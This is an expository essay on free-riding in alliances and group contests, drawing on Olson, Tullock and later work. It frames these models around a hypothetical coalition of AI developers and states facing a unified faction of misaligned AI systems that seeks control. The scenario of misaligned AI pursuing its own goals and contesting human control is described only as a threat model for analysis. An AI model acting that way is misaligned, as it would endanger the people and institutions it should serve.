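# Free-riding within coalitions that face a single unified opponent

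## The problem of many allies and one opponent

When several parties all gain from the defeat of the same opponent, each can hope that the others will bring it about. Economists call this free-riding, which means contributing less because other people's contributions also benefit you. They have long studied it in tariffs, trade unions and military alliances. It also matters in AI safety, where one question is whether a large but divided group of AI developers and governments could hold off a much smaller but unified opponent.

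Suppose that ten parties each hold 10% of the resources that matter in a conflict over advanced AI (computing power, money, energy and skilled people). Nine of them are laboratories, firms and states whose AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems pursue the goals their operators intend. The tenth is a faction of misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals of their own and want control at everyone else's expense. A single commander in charge of the nine could match everything the faction spends and still have 80% of all the resources left. The question is whether the majority keeps its advantage when each of the nine instead decides alone how much to spend on defence (securing its data centres, hunting for rogue systems, building countermeasures) and how much to keep for its own plans.

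A coalition with more resources than its opponent can still be likely to lose if its members hold back. Suppose nine allies hold 90 units of resources between them and face a faction that holds 10 and spends all of it. Assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the allies also spend everything, their chance of winning is 90%. If each spends a ninth of what it holds, they spend 10 in total and their chance falls to 50%. If each spends a twentieth, they spend 4.5 in total and their chance falls to 31%.

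The nine form a coalition, meaning several independent decision-makers who all gain if their side wins. The faction is a unified adversary, meaning that one decision-maker, or members with a shared goal, choose its whole effort. It is a large assumption that misaligned systems would really share a goal.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern of ownership is plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owning chips is only partly the same business as building the leading models. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

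### Why each ally holds back

David Hume described the difficulty in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project fails if he does not do his part, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* credits Hume with an explicit and general account of a problem that Thomas Hobbes had left implicit.

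The allies in the opening case would produce a public good, which is a benefit that members enjoy whether or not they contributed, and that one member's use does not reduce for the others. National defence is a standard example, because an army that keeps out an invader also protects people who evaded their taxes. Similarly, if the faction were defeated, a laboratory that had spent nothing against it would be as safe as one that had spent half its budget.

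Suppose a defensive measure costs 30 million dollars and is worth 10 million to each of nine allies. Together they would gain 90 million, but any ally that paid alone would lose 20 million, so nobody pays. If the measure cost 8 million instead, each ally would do better to pay than to go without, but better still if another ally paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the first outcome, where the group never produces the good, from the second, where some members produce it and the rest free-ride. So free-riding need not mean that everyone refuses to contribute. A householder who would evade the tax for a police force of thousands may well join a neighbourhood patrol where there are no police.

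The example depends on each ally's stake of 10 million. A stake is what winning rather than losing is worth to one member or one side. An ally that weighs only its own stake ignores the other 80 million.

The American economist Mancur Olson made this into a general theory of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson (2008) restated it in an article for a dictionary of economics, using the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost never decide whether it passes. Each member's share of the benefit from what he does for the group also shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth in a group of ten identical members to a millionth in a group of a million.

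Olson made an exception for small groups. Two large firms in one industry will each notice what the other does, and they have reason to bargain until they reach the result that is best for both. Nine laboratories and states look more like the two firms than like the farmers. That is a reason for caution about the models that follow, in which every ally chooses alone, without bargaining.

### One against one

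Unlike a meadow being drained, an opponent resists, and how hard it fights depends on how hard the other side fights. Economists model such situations as contests, which the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines as competition for a prize through costly actions. Examples include wars, lawsuits, elections and patent races. In the standard model, neither side can recover its effort, whether it wins or loses. When the competitors are groups rather than individuals, the model is called a group contest.

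Any such model needs a contest success function, the rule that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the usual one in 1980, in work on the resources that people burn in pursuit of political favours. If one side's effort is X and the other's is Y, the first side wins with probability

p = X / (X + Y)

and if neither makes any effort, each has a chance of one half. This is the lottery form, since it works like a raffle in which each side buys tickets and one ticket wins.

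The lottery rule is a modelling choice that affects the results. It belongs to a wider family of rules, described in Sheremeta's *Behavior in Group Contests* (2015), in which each effort is raised to a power r before the chances of winning are calculated. The lottery has r = 1. With 90 units of effort against 10, the larger side wins 90% of the time in the lottery, about 99% of the time if r is 2, and only 75% of the time if r is one half. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the side with the greater effort is certain to win. Corchón's *The theory of contests* (2007) reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that a few conditions imply this family, including that more effort raises a side's chance of winning and that the unit of measurement makes no difference. Corchón finds most of the conditions reasonable and one debatable. These results don't settle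 which r would suit a conflict with AI systems, where a single successful intrusion might decide a great deal.

The case of one player against one can be solved in a few lines. Let both sides have the same stake V, and let each unit of effort cost one unit of money. The first side expects to gain

V · X / (X + Y) − X

For the side whose effort is X, one more unit raises the chance of winning by Y / (X + Y)², so that unit is worth V · Y / (X + Y)². The side gains by adding effort until this value falls to 1, the cost of the unit. The other side likewise stops where V · X / (X + Y)² equals 1. Both conditions hold only if X equals Y, which gives V / (4X) = 1, so X = V/4. Each side therefore spends a quarter of what is at stake and wins half the time.

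This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. With a stake of 100, each side spends 25. If one side spent 26, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to just under 51%, which is worth 0.98 but costs 1. If it spent 24, it would save 1 but lose 1.02 in expected winnings. Corchón's survey shows that n identical contestants competing for a stake V each spend (n − 1)V/n² in the only equilibrium, which is V/4 when there are two. This spending is wasteful because if both sides agreed to spend 1 instead of 25, the odds would stay even and each would be 24 better off. However, either side could then gain by breaking the agreement.

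Dividing one side's first-order condition by the other's shows that the ratio of their efforts equals the ratio of their stakes. A side with twice as much to lose as its opponent therefore exerts twice as much effort and wins two times in three.

Resources do not appear in this solution. A party that owns 90% of the world and a party that owns 10% of it would spend the same amount if they had equal stakes and the poorer one had at least V/4 to spend. Greater wealth helps only if the poorer side runs out of resources or has a higher cost of effort. The outcome therefore depends on how much of their 90% the majority's members want to spend.

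The equilibrium is more useful as a benchmark than as a prediction of what people will spend. Sheremeta reviewed laboratory studies and found that participants in group contests almost always spend more than the theory predicts, in some experiments up to five times as much.

### Spending too little and losing

Long before Tullock, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described a contest between many and one. His example comes from the French edition of his *Manual of Political Economy*, a book first published in Italian in 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pareto, Vilfredo*. A protective tariff costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. Pareto expected the one to fight hard, the thousand to resist weakly, and the tariff to pass, even though the total loss equals the gain.

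In the lottery contest, each of the thousand weighs a further centime of resistance against only their own stake of one franc. If their efforts add up and every unit costs the same, they spend as much in total as the member with the highest stake would spend alone. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, find the same pattern in their model, where only the member with the highest stake in each group spends anything as long as nobody sabotages their own side. The thousand therefore resist only as much as one person with a franc to lose, and their chance of beating an opponent with a thousand francs to gain is 1 in 1,001. In equilibrium the beneficiary spends only about one franc because hardly anyone resists, whereas Pareto thought he would expend a great deal of energy.

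A coalition's united benchmark is the effort it would make, and its chance of winning, if one decision-maker set its total effort. For the thousand, that decision-maker would have a thousand francs at stake, spend 250 and win half the time.

Suppose three allies each have 300 at stake against an opponent with 100 at stake. If each ally decides separately how hard to fight, the three together fight like one player with a stake of 300, whereas they would fight like one with a stake of 900 if they were united.

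| Coalition | Its effort | Opponent's effort | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto's thousand, each deciding alone | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pareto's thousand, united | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Three allies, each deciding alone | 56 | 19 | 75% |
| Three allies, united | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Both coalitions underinvest, spending less than they would if united. The three allies still beat their opponent three times in four despite free-riding. Their division lowers their chance of winning by 15 percentage points, partly because they spend less and partly because their weakness encourages the opponent to spend twice what it would against a united front.

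Whether a coalition falls short of its own benchmark is a separate question from whether it loses to its opponent. Olson wrote in 1965 that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), reply that arguments of this kind conflate two claims, that each member contributes less in a larger group and that the larger group is less successful. Economists broadly agree on the first, but success depends on the group's total contribution, and many small contributions can add up to more than a few large ones.

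The nine allies' chances against the faction therefore depend heavily on what each ally stands to lose. Each of Pareto's thousand had a stake one thousandth the size of the opponent's. A state or a laboratory that expects to lose everything under a misaligned faction may have a stake as large as the faction's own. In that case, nine allies deciding alone would have even odds in the lottery model, despite holding nine-tenths of the world's resources, compared with 90% if they united. The even odds assume that an ally's last unit of effort is no harder to provide than its first. Esteban and Ray consider that assumption unrealistic, since money gets harder to raise and time harder to spare as a member gives more. If effort does get harder in this way, spreading the work over nine allies reduces the total burden and improves the coalition's chances.

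## Why allies spend too little and the largest pays most

In the early 1960s, many observers in the United States complained that it carried too much of the cost of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states against the Soviet Union. The European members seemed to have more reason to make sacrifices, since they were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. NATO also kept failing to provide the number of divisions its members had declared necessary. Some people attributed these problems to American virtue and irresponsible allies. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) examined whether countries that simply followed their own interests would behave the same way. Their model predicts that allies together buy too little defence, and that the largest ally's share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit.

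### How one ally's spending replaces another's

The model starts with a nation that divides its income between defence and everything else. Without allies, the nation buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than the other goods it would give up. An ally's forces protect it too, and this free defence has the same effect as a rise in income. A nation usually spends only part of a rise in income on defence, so it cuts its own defence budget and spends the savings on other things.

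A reaction curve shows how much a nation will spend on defence for each amount its allies might spend. The alliance settles where the members' curves cross, because at any other point at least one nation would change its spending in response to what the others spend.

Suppose that two nations have incomes of 100 and 95 billion dollars. Each wants to devote a tenth of its resources to defence, and counts any defence it gets free from its ally as part of those resources. Alone, they would spend 10 and 9.5 billion. As allies, each cuts its spending by 90 cents for every dollar the other spends. In equilibrium, the larger nation spends 7.6 billion and the smaller 2.6 billion. Their incomes differ by only 5%, yet one pays almost three times as much as the other. If the smaller nation's income were 90 billion or less, it would pay nothing.

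Both nations still gain from the alliance. Each now has 10.3 billion dollars' worth of defence, which is more than either had alone, and each pays less than before. Free-riding makes an alliance less useful than it could be, but not worse than no alliance.

Olson and Zeckhauser explain the imbalance with two invented countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version, the amount a country has already spent doesn't affect how much it values further defence. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4. If they kept buying these amounts as allies, they would have 14 units, and the last would be worth less to either country than it cost. Big Atlantis would cut back until the total was 10. Little Atlantis never wanted more than 4 in total, so it has no reason to pay for any. The only stable outcome is that Big Atlantis provides all 10 units.

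The imbalance is less extreme, but does not disappear, if defence gets harder to afford as a country spends more on it. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population and national income of Little Atlantis, and people in both countries have the same incomes and tastes. If the burden were proportional, Big Atlantis would supply twice as much defence. Both countries would enjoy the same total, but one more unit would protect twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so it would be worth twice as much there while costing the same in either country. It could not be worth exactly its cost to both, so either Big Atlantis would want to buy more or Little Atlantis would want to buy less.

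The member with the largest stake pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. That member may not be the richest. If two allies have equal incomes but one borders the enemy and worries more, that ally will carry the larger burden. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson’s exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, prove two further versions of the claim, in which the burden falls on the members who care most about the public good or on those who are best at producing it.

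In the NATO data for 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser also looked at the United Nations, which asks each member for a set contribution that some fail to pay in full. Among 97 members in 1961, those with larger economies tended to pay a larger share of it, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The evidence on foreign aid was less certain. Rich countries with larger economies tended to give a larger share of their income in aid in 1960 (a correlation of 0.77), but the link was weaker in 1962 (0.44) and not statistically significant.

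### Why the total falls short

The amount of money that a nation would give up for one more unit of defence is its marginal rate of substitution, or MRS. The cost of producing that unit is the marginal cost, or MC. An ally that decides alone keeps buying until the unit is worth only its cost. If all N allies are paying, they come to rest where

MRS₁ = MRS₂ = … = MRS_N = MC

Every unit benefits all of the allies at once, though, so the amount that would serve them best satisfies a different condition:

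MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRS_N = MC

In the two-nation example, a single government with their combined income of 195 billion dollars would spend a tenth of it, or 19.5 billion, while the two separate governments together spend 10.3 billion.

"Too little" here means too little by the members' own preferences. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that some alliances might well deserve smaller budgets. They also saw no use in telling small allies to pay a fair share, because small allies' low contributions, like large allies' high ones, follow from their interests.

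### War, private motives and shared bills

The burden evens out if allies do not cut their own defence when others provide it for them. Allies behave this way when defence is what Olson and Zeckhauser call a superior good, meaning one on which a nation would spend all of any increase in its income. They think defence comes close to this in all-out war or extreme insecurity. As the United States mobilized and strengthened the Allied side between 1941 and 1944, Britain kept up its own war effort and may even have increased it.

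One country in one war is weak evidence, but the logic is clear enough. The exception removes only the imbalance between allies. Total spending remains too low, because an ally that refuses to cut its spending still weighs the cost of each further unit against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to the others. The exception also may not extend to preparations made before an emergency, when a government or laboratory still has other attractive uses for its money.

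Private motives help with both problems. When Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, its aim had nothing to do with NATO, but the troops could also add to NATO's strength. Allies that distrust one another may likewise keep larger forces in case they one day fall out. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance need not weaken when its members become less friendly, because they have more soldiers even though they coordinate badly and get less from each one. They even advised the United States not to hope for too much unity, because the other members might then contribute less. In *A rent‐seeking model of international competition and alliances*, Linster later confirmed in a contest model that an alliance may become less effective as its members' interests become more closely aligned.

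Allies can also remove the shortfall by splitting the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what each gains from it. An ally that receives a tenth of the benefit and pays a tenth of the cost will want the total that is best for the alliance. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, suggested fixing each country's percentage and leaving the total open. A country with a 10% share would then know that every dollar it agreed to spend would bring in nine dollars from its allies.

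NATO already paid for its common supply depots and pipelines in roughly this way, using percentages the members had negotiated. Olson and Zeckhauser found that smaller members tended to devote a larger share of their income to these facilities than larger members did, the reverse of the pattern for defence spending in general. The rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on the facilities was −0.54. The result fits the theory, but it could also be explained by the private reasons many of the smaller members had to pay. The facilities all stood in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host country.

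A full political union would also solve the problem, since a single government would weigh all the benefits together and could require each part to contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser thought even a union among NATO's smaller members could help, because its people would have more reason to pay for the common defence.

### Why the largest ally has a weak hand

Olson and Zeckhauser give several reasons why alliances differ from the two large firms that Olson expected to bargain with each other. Otherwise, one might expect the largest ally in a small alliance to threaten to stop paying unless the others do more.

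A large ally's threat to disarm unless the others pay more is hard to believe because carrying it out could do irreversible harm. If the United States had disarmed to make Europe pay, and the Soviet Union had then taken away its independence, later savings on defence would have been of little use. Expelling a free-rider is no better, because the enemy becomes stronger if that ally falls to it. The remaining allies then lose, unlike a firm, which gains when a competitor goes bankrupt. The large ally also has less to gain from hard bargaining than a small one does, because the most it can win is a modest addition to the alliance's forces from a small country.

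A treaty can further weaken the large ally's bargaining position. Before signing, the large ally can threaten not to defend the others, but alliance treaties usually remove that option by binding members for the full term without specifying how much each will pay. Even without a treaty, a common danger gives countries reason to treat one another as allies, so a free-rider may lose very little by staying out of the formal organization.

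### Three allies against an opponent that responds

Olson and Zeckhauser assume that countries can buy security at a fixed price, as they might buy roads. The enemy in their model makes no choices, unlike the opponent in a contest.

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, analysed contests of this kind between groups of different sizes. Baik (2001), in *Effort Levels in Contests*, first published in 1993, worked out how much individual members and whole groups spend. The main result explains why Pareto's thousand resist only as hard as one of them would, and it is easy to derive in the lottery form. Let X be the sum of the allies' efforts and Y the opponent's effort. One more unit of effort raises the coalition's chance of winning by Y / (X + Y)², whichever ally makes it. To an ally with stake v, that unit is worth v · Y / (X + Y)² and costs 1. The cost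 and the improvement in the odds are the same for every ally, so only the stake differs.

Suppose that three allies have stakes of 60, 30 and 10 and face a unified adversary with a stake of 100. If the middle ally contributed, it would spend until one more unit was worth exactly 1 to it, which is what a unit costs. But that unit would be worth 2 to the ally with a stake of 60, which would keep spending until a further unit was worth only 1 to it. A further unit would then be worth 0.5 to the middle ally and about 0.17 to the smallest, so neither would contribute. Baik and Lee use this argument in their proof that only the member with the highest stake contributes.

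The coalition therefore fights exactly as hard as its highest-stake member would fight alone. If that member's stake is v and the opponent's is W, the two conditions for equilibrium give

X = v²W / (v + W)² and Y = vW² / (v + W)²

With v = 60 and W = 100, the coalition spends 14.1 and the opponent 23.4. Their efforts have the same ratio as their stakes, 0.6, and the coalition wins 37.5% of the time. If the three allies chose their effort as one player, their combined stake would match the opponent's and they would win half the time.

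The last column of the table shows the three allies' combined payoff, which is their total stake of 100 multiplied by their chance of winning, minus what they spend.

| How the allies decide | Their effort | Opponent's effort | Chance of winning | Net value to the allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 14.1 | 23.4 | 37.5% | 23.4 |
| The two smallest merge | 14.1 | 23.4 | 37.5% | 23.4 |
| The two largest merge | 22.4 | 24.9 | 47.4% | 24.9 |
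| All three unite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0% | 25.0 |

Merging the two smallest allies changes nothing, because their joint stake of 40 is still below the largest ally's 60 and they continue to free-ride. The union of small members that Olson and Zeckhauser recommended would therefore help in this model only if it created a new highest-stake member. Merging the two largest allies makes up most of the shortfall, but they gain only 0.5 between them after paying for the extra effort, while the smallest ally gains 1.0 by doing nothing. Forming a union is therefore also a public good, and members may leave it to others.

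The ally with the most at stake receives 60% of the benefit but pays all of the cost, so its expected gain is only 8.4. The middle ally, with half the stake, gains 11.3 without spending anything. If the largest ally could bind itself to spend nothing, the middle one would take over and spend 5.3. The coalition's chance of winning would drop to 23.1%, but the largest ally's expected gain would rise to 13.8. Again, the commitment would not be credible, because at those levels of effort each further unit would be worth 2 to the largest ally, and the others would expect it to give in and spend.

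Cost-sharing brings the allies' total effort back to the united benchmark, as it does in the theory of alliances. If the middle ally pays 30% of the cost of each unit, it wants more effort until 30 · Y / (X + Y)² falls to 0.3. A single player with a stake of 100 would stop at the same point, as would the other two allies if they paid 60% and 10% of the cost. But the two smaller allies would reject these shares because they do better by free-riding. The middle one would get 7.5 instead of 11.3, and the smallest 2.5 instead of 3.8. All three would gain from uniting only if the largest paid between 80% and 86% of the total bill. An efficient agreement is therefore possible, but it would still look very unfair to the largest ally.

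When several members share the highest stake, the theory determines the total they spend but not who pays it. Nine allies with stakes of 100 each, facing an opponent with the same stake, would spend 25 in all. One of them could pay the whole amount, or each could pay about 2.8. As Sheremeta notes, all but one might free-ride, although groups in the laboratory free-ride far less. Having more members does not by itself reduce a coalition's chances in this setting. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* summarizes Katz and colleagues as showing that a larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one.

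### Where the result gives way

The claim that one member pays for everything depends on several simplifications. It assumes that efforts add up, so that one ally's unit can replace another's, and that the last unit costs no more than the first. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted the assumption about costs for conventional armies, because calling up more of the population becomes steadily more expensive. A small country can get a fair amount of defence from the first few per cent of its income, so it may contribute something even when a large ally contributes much more.

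Whether smaller members contribute can also depend on timing. Cai analyses a contest in which the first side to win a set number of battles takes the prize. Members with lower stakes may exert effort in the earlier battles, but only those with higher stakes might do so throughout.

Limited budgets can reduce the harm from free-riding. Suppose that each of the three allies can spend at most 2, while the opponent has plenty. The largest ally spends its 2. The middle ally wants the coalition to spend far more than that, so it adds its own 2. The smallest spends nothing. The coalition wins 20% of the time, compared with 24.5% if all three pooled their budgets. Free-riding therefore lowers its chance of winning by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when budgets were unlimited. If each ally could spend at most 0.2, all three would spend everything they had, and pooling their budgets would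 not improve their chance of winning.

Tight budgets ease the free-rider problem, but they do so by weakening the coalition. Members with the highest stakes still pay first. Those with lower stakes rely on them and start to pay only when every member with higher stakes has run out of money.

### When more effort leaves the allies worse off

In the table, uniting raises the coalition's chance of winning by a third but its net value by only 7%, because the extra effort offsets most of the gain. Against a stronger opponent, uniting can leave the allies worse off. Suppose the opponent's stake is 400 and the allies' stakes are still 60, 30 and 10. Deciding separately, the allies spend 6.8, win 13% of the time and have a net value of 6.2. United, they spend 16 and win 20% of the time, but the opponent raises its effort from 45 to 64 and the allies' net value falls to 4.0.

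Economists found this problem when they added an adversary to the theory of alliances. Bruce's *Defence Expenditures by Countries in Allied and Adversarial Relationships* showed that once an arms race has a cost, a treaty to increase the allies' defence spending may leave them worse off, contrary to what Olson and Zeckhauser had presumed. Even a treaty that helps the alliance may harm the world as a whole, since the other side has the same reason to make one. Ihori's *Defense Expenditures and Allied Cooperation* (2000) describes it as well known that two allies and their adversary may all lose when the allies cooperate, but finds that cooperation can be beneficial when each bloc contains many countries, even if each bloc's weapons greatly reduce the other's security.

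These results concern what the allies have left after paying for the conflict. Their chance of winning, by contrast, always rises in the lottery model when they unite. Outsiders who would suffer from the coalition's defeat but contribute nothing to its effort would therefore want it to unite even when its members would rather not.

### Members who want their own side to lose

So far every member has gained from victory, though by different amounts. But some coalitions include a member that would lose from it, perhaps because it fears what the others would do with their power afterwards. In Baik and Lee's example, regions compete to host an airport, which some residents want for the jobs but others oppose because of the noise. Each resident can spend effort to help the region's bid or to sabotage it. A group's effective effort is its constructive effort minus θ times its sabotage, where θ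 is the amount of constructive effort that one unit of sabotage cancels.

In equilibrium, no member both contributes and sabotages. Each additional unit of sabotage lowers the group's chance of winning by more than the unit before, so a member does best either by doing nothing or by cancelling the group's whole effort. In the earlier example, allies with stakes of 60, 30 and 10 face an opponent with a stake of 100. If the coalition also has a fourth member that would be harmed by winning, and θ equals 1, that member needs 14.1 units of sabotage to cancel the coalition's effort. Doing so removes a 37.5% chance of the harm, which is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 37.5. Below this threshold, the fourth member does nothing and the coalition fights as if it were not there. If sabotage were three times as effective, the threshold would fall to 12.5.

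Above the threshold, no set of fixed choices is stable. If the largest ally expected the dissident to cancel everything, it would not spend 14.1, and the dissident would have nothing to cancel. When both groups contain members who would be worse off if their group won, Baik and Lee find another equilibrium, in which sabotage is so effective that only one saboteur in each group spends anything and the groups in effect compete to lose. If the strongest supporter and the strongest dissident in each group have equally large stakes, nobody sabotages when θ is at most one half, and only saboteurs spend when θ is at least 2. This kind of contest could not arise against a unified adversary that wants to win, because it has no saboteurs.

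A dissident might instead help the opponent directly. *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik, 2023) shows that the highest-stake rule then applies across the two groups, so of all those who want a given side to win, only the one with the most at stake spends anything. A member that would lose 80 if the coalition won gives the opponent nothing, because the opponent has a stake of 100 and already spends more than this member would choose to. If the member would lose 150, and its help was as effective as the opponent's own effort, it would supply all the effort against the coalition. The opponent would free-ride on that member, and the coalition's chance of winning would fall from 37.5% to 28.6%.

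## When larger groups do better and when they do worse

If effort has a constant cost and allies' efforts add up, a coalition fights only as hard as its highest-stake member would fight alone. Adding allies then does not change its strength. Olson went further and thought that larger groups would be worse at advancing their common interests. Economists call this claim the group-size paradox, because one would expect a group with more people and resources to get its way more often.

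Large groups might do worse because each member has less effect on the result and, if the members must divide what they win, gets a smaller portion. Esteban and Ray doubted that these disadvantages were enough to make large groups fail, partly because rulers have long tried to split up their opponents. If smaller groups were more effective, splitting them up would strengthen the opposition. Lobbies would also splinter. The poorest would organize alone and argue that people slightly better off did not deserve support, whereas real lobbies usually appeal to a broad category of people. These informal observations suggest that Olson's claim holds only under certain conditions, though broad lobbies may have other causes.

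### Shared prizes and rising costs

In Esteban and Ray's model, several groups compete for a prize under the lottery rule. The prize can have a public part, P, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, such as a shorter working day. It can also have a private part, M, which the members divide equally, such as rights to a fixed amount of water. The weight of the public part is λ, which runs from 0 for a fully divisible prize to 1 for a fully public one. In a group of N members, winning is worth

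w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N

to each of them.

The other factor is how quickly effort becomes harder to provide. The marginal cost, c′(a), is the cost of one more unit to a member who already provides a units. Its elasticity, α, is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when effort rises by 1%. If α is 0, every unit costs the same and total cost is linear. If α is 1, doubling effort doubles marginal cost and total cost is quadratic. If α is 3, doubling effort multiplies marginal cost by eight.

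Each member adds effort until

(1 − p)w / A = c′(a)

where p is the group's chance of winning and A is the total effort of all the groups. The left side is what one more unit is worth to the member who provides it.

Whether the larger group wins more often depends on α and on θ, the fraction of a member's benefit that comes from the public part of the prize. If α is constant, the larger of two groups wins more often whenever θ + α is greater than 1, with θ measured in the smaller group. Under the same condition, a group improves its chances by admitting new members, even after the other groups respond.

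The condition becomes easier to meet as groups grow, because the private part is divided among more members. If P and M are equal and have equal weight, the public part makes up half of the benefit to a lone player, but 90% of the benefit to each member of a group of nine. Olson's result is guaranteed for groups of every size in only one case, when the marginal cost is constant and the prize is fully divisible.

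### Why steep costs reverse the paradox

Suppose a group fighting for a fully divisible prize doubles its membership. Each member's share halves, so each stops adding effort at half the previous marginal cost. With quadratic costs, this means each member exerts half as much effort, so the group's total effort stays the same.

Doubling a group's size halves each member's portion. If α is 3, each member's effort then falls by only about a fifth, and the group's total rises by 59%. If α is one half, each member's effort falls to a quarter of its previous level, and the total halves. These figures exclude how the two sides then react to each other, which changes the size of the effects but not their direction. When work gets harder steeply with each additional unit, a large group has an advantage because each member is still doing the easier early units.

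Costs steeper than quadratic therefore reverse the paradox even for a prize that the winners must divide completely. With exactly quadratic costs and a fully divisible prize, group size makes no difference. A formula from Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, makes this easy to see. If efforts add up, a group of n members facing a group of k members wins with probability

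p = nˢ / (nˢ + kˢ), where s = 1 − (1 + β)/(1 + α)

and β measures how far members must divide the prize, from 0 for a fully public prize to 1 for a fully divisible one. Quadratic costs and a fully divisible prize give s = 0, so each group wins half the time whatever its size. A linear cost and a fully public prize also give s = 0, which is the result of Katz and colleagues for public prizes.

### Winning more often is different from being better off

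As a group grows, it can win more often while each member gets less. Esteban and Ray prove that each member's expected payoff rises with group size if the prize is fully public and falls if it is fully divisible, however steep the costs.

Suppose nine people with quadratic costs compete against one person for a prize worth 100. If the prize is public, the nine win 75% of the time, and each expects about 74 after the cost of effort, compared with 16 for their opponent. If they must divide the prize, they win half the time, and each expects 5.4, compared with 37.5 for the opponent.

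This difference affects which groups are willing to fight. Mayoral and Ray (2016), in *Groups in Conflict*, studied 1,475 ethnic groups in 145 countries between 1960 and 2006. Smaller groups were more likely to be in conflict when their homelands had oil, which the winners can divide. Larger groups were more likely to be in conflict where autocratic rule made political power more valuable. In their model, a small group is less likely to win than a large one but may have more to gain. With quadratic costs, a group with a tenth of the population wins one time in four. After costs, it can expect about 16% of a divisible prize, more than the 10% it would get if the prize were divided equally per person in peacetime.

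Mayoral and Ray assume that a single leader sets the effort on each side, so their results cannot measure how much free-riding harms a group. But the results give a reason why a small faction under one command might start a fight it would probably lose.

### Where Olson is right

Olson's conclusion also holds when the cost of a good grows with the number of people who use it. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, give the example of a researcher who buys a $500 computer terminal for a department to share. The researcher gets a tenth of the benefit in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of 100, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the researcher values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one.

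The sociologists Oliver and Marwell argue that few of the goods people organize to obtain are like this. Defending a border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it, so contributing is no less worthwhile for any one person when the population is larger. A larger population is also more likely to include somebody willing and able to pay. If one person in 100 would pay for the whole good, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including one, a group of 100 has a 63% chance, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one.

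Larger groups may need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, a group wants a software package that costs $125, and its members would give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the package. If a few would give much more than the rest, a group of 100 could buy it with 15 contributors and a group of 10,000 with seven, since the larger group includes more unusually generous or wealthy people.

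Some costs of defending against an AI faction would probably stay fixed as the coalition grows, while others would rise. A tool for detecting rogue systems costs about the same to develop however many laboratories use it, but every additional data centre needs its own guards and security staff. Nine allies are also too few to count on one being generous by chance, so much depends on who they are.

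Larger groups can also do worse, as Olson argued, when a project needs several contributors and nobody knows who they will be. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study a group that gets a public good only if at least a certain number of members contribute. Each contributor gives a fixed amount and doesn't get it back if the project fails. Members cannot assign roles, so each contributes with the same probability. They prove that, even in the best equilibrium of this kind, larger groups succeed less often and each member gains less.

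Suppose a project needs two contributors and contributing costs a fifth of each member's benefit from success. A group of three succeeds 96% of the time, a group of four 91% and a group of nine 80%. If contributing costs two-fifths of the benefit instead, groups of up to seven can still succeed some of the time, but in groups of eight or more nobody contributes. Allies that talk to each other could avoid this problem by agreeing on which two will contribute, so the model fits allies that must act before they can consult.

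### Efforts that reinforce one another

An impact function is the rule that combines members' efforts into a group's strength. So far, that rule has been to add the efforts together. In *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011) examine which features of the impact function help large groups.

When every member has the same stake, two features determine whether larger groups do worse. The first is whether the same total effort counts for more when more people provide it, which Kolmar and Rommeswinkel call group-size bias. For example, 100,000 people who demonstrate for one hour may get more attention than 10,000 who demonstrate for ten. The second is returns to scale, meaning whether a group doubles its strength when all its members double their effort. Group-size bias helps large groups, while diminishing returns hurt them. Esteban and Ray's rising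 costs are equivalent to a mixture of the two, which is why the result depends on how steep the costs are.

Members' efforts are complementary if each accomplishes more when the others work too. In *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts* (2013), the same two economists found that complementarity has no effect when a group's members have equal stakes and lowers the group's chance of winning when their stakes differ. This is surprising because an ally that does nothing also makes its partners less effective, which might seem to discourage free-riding.

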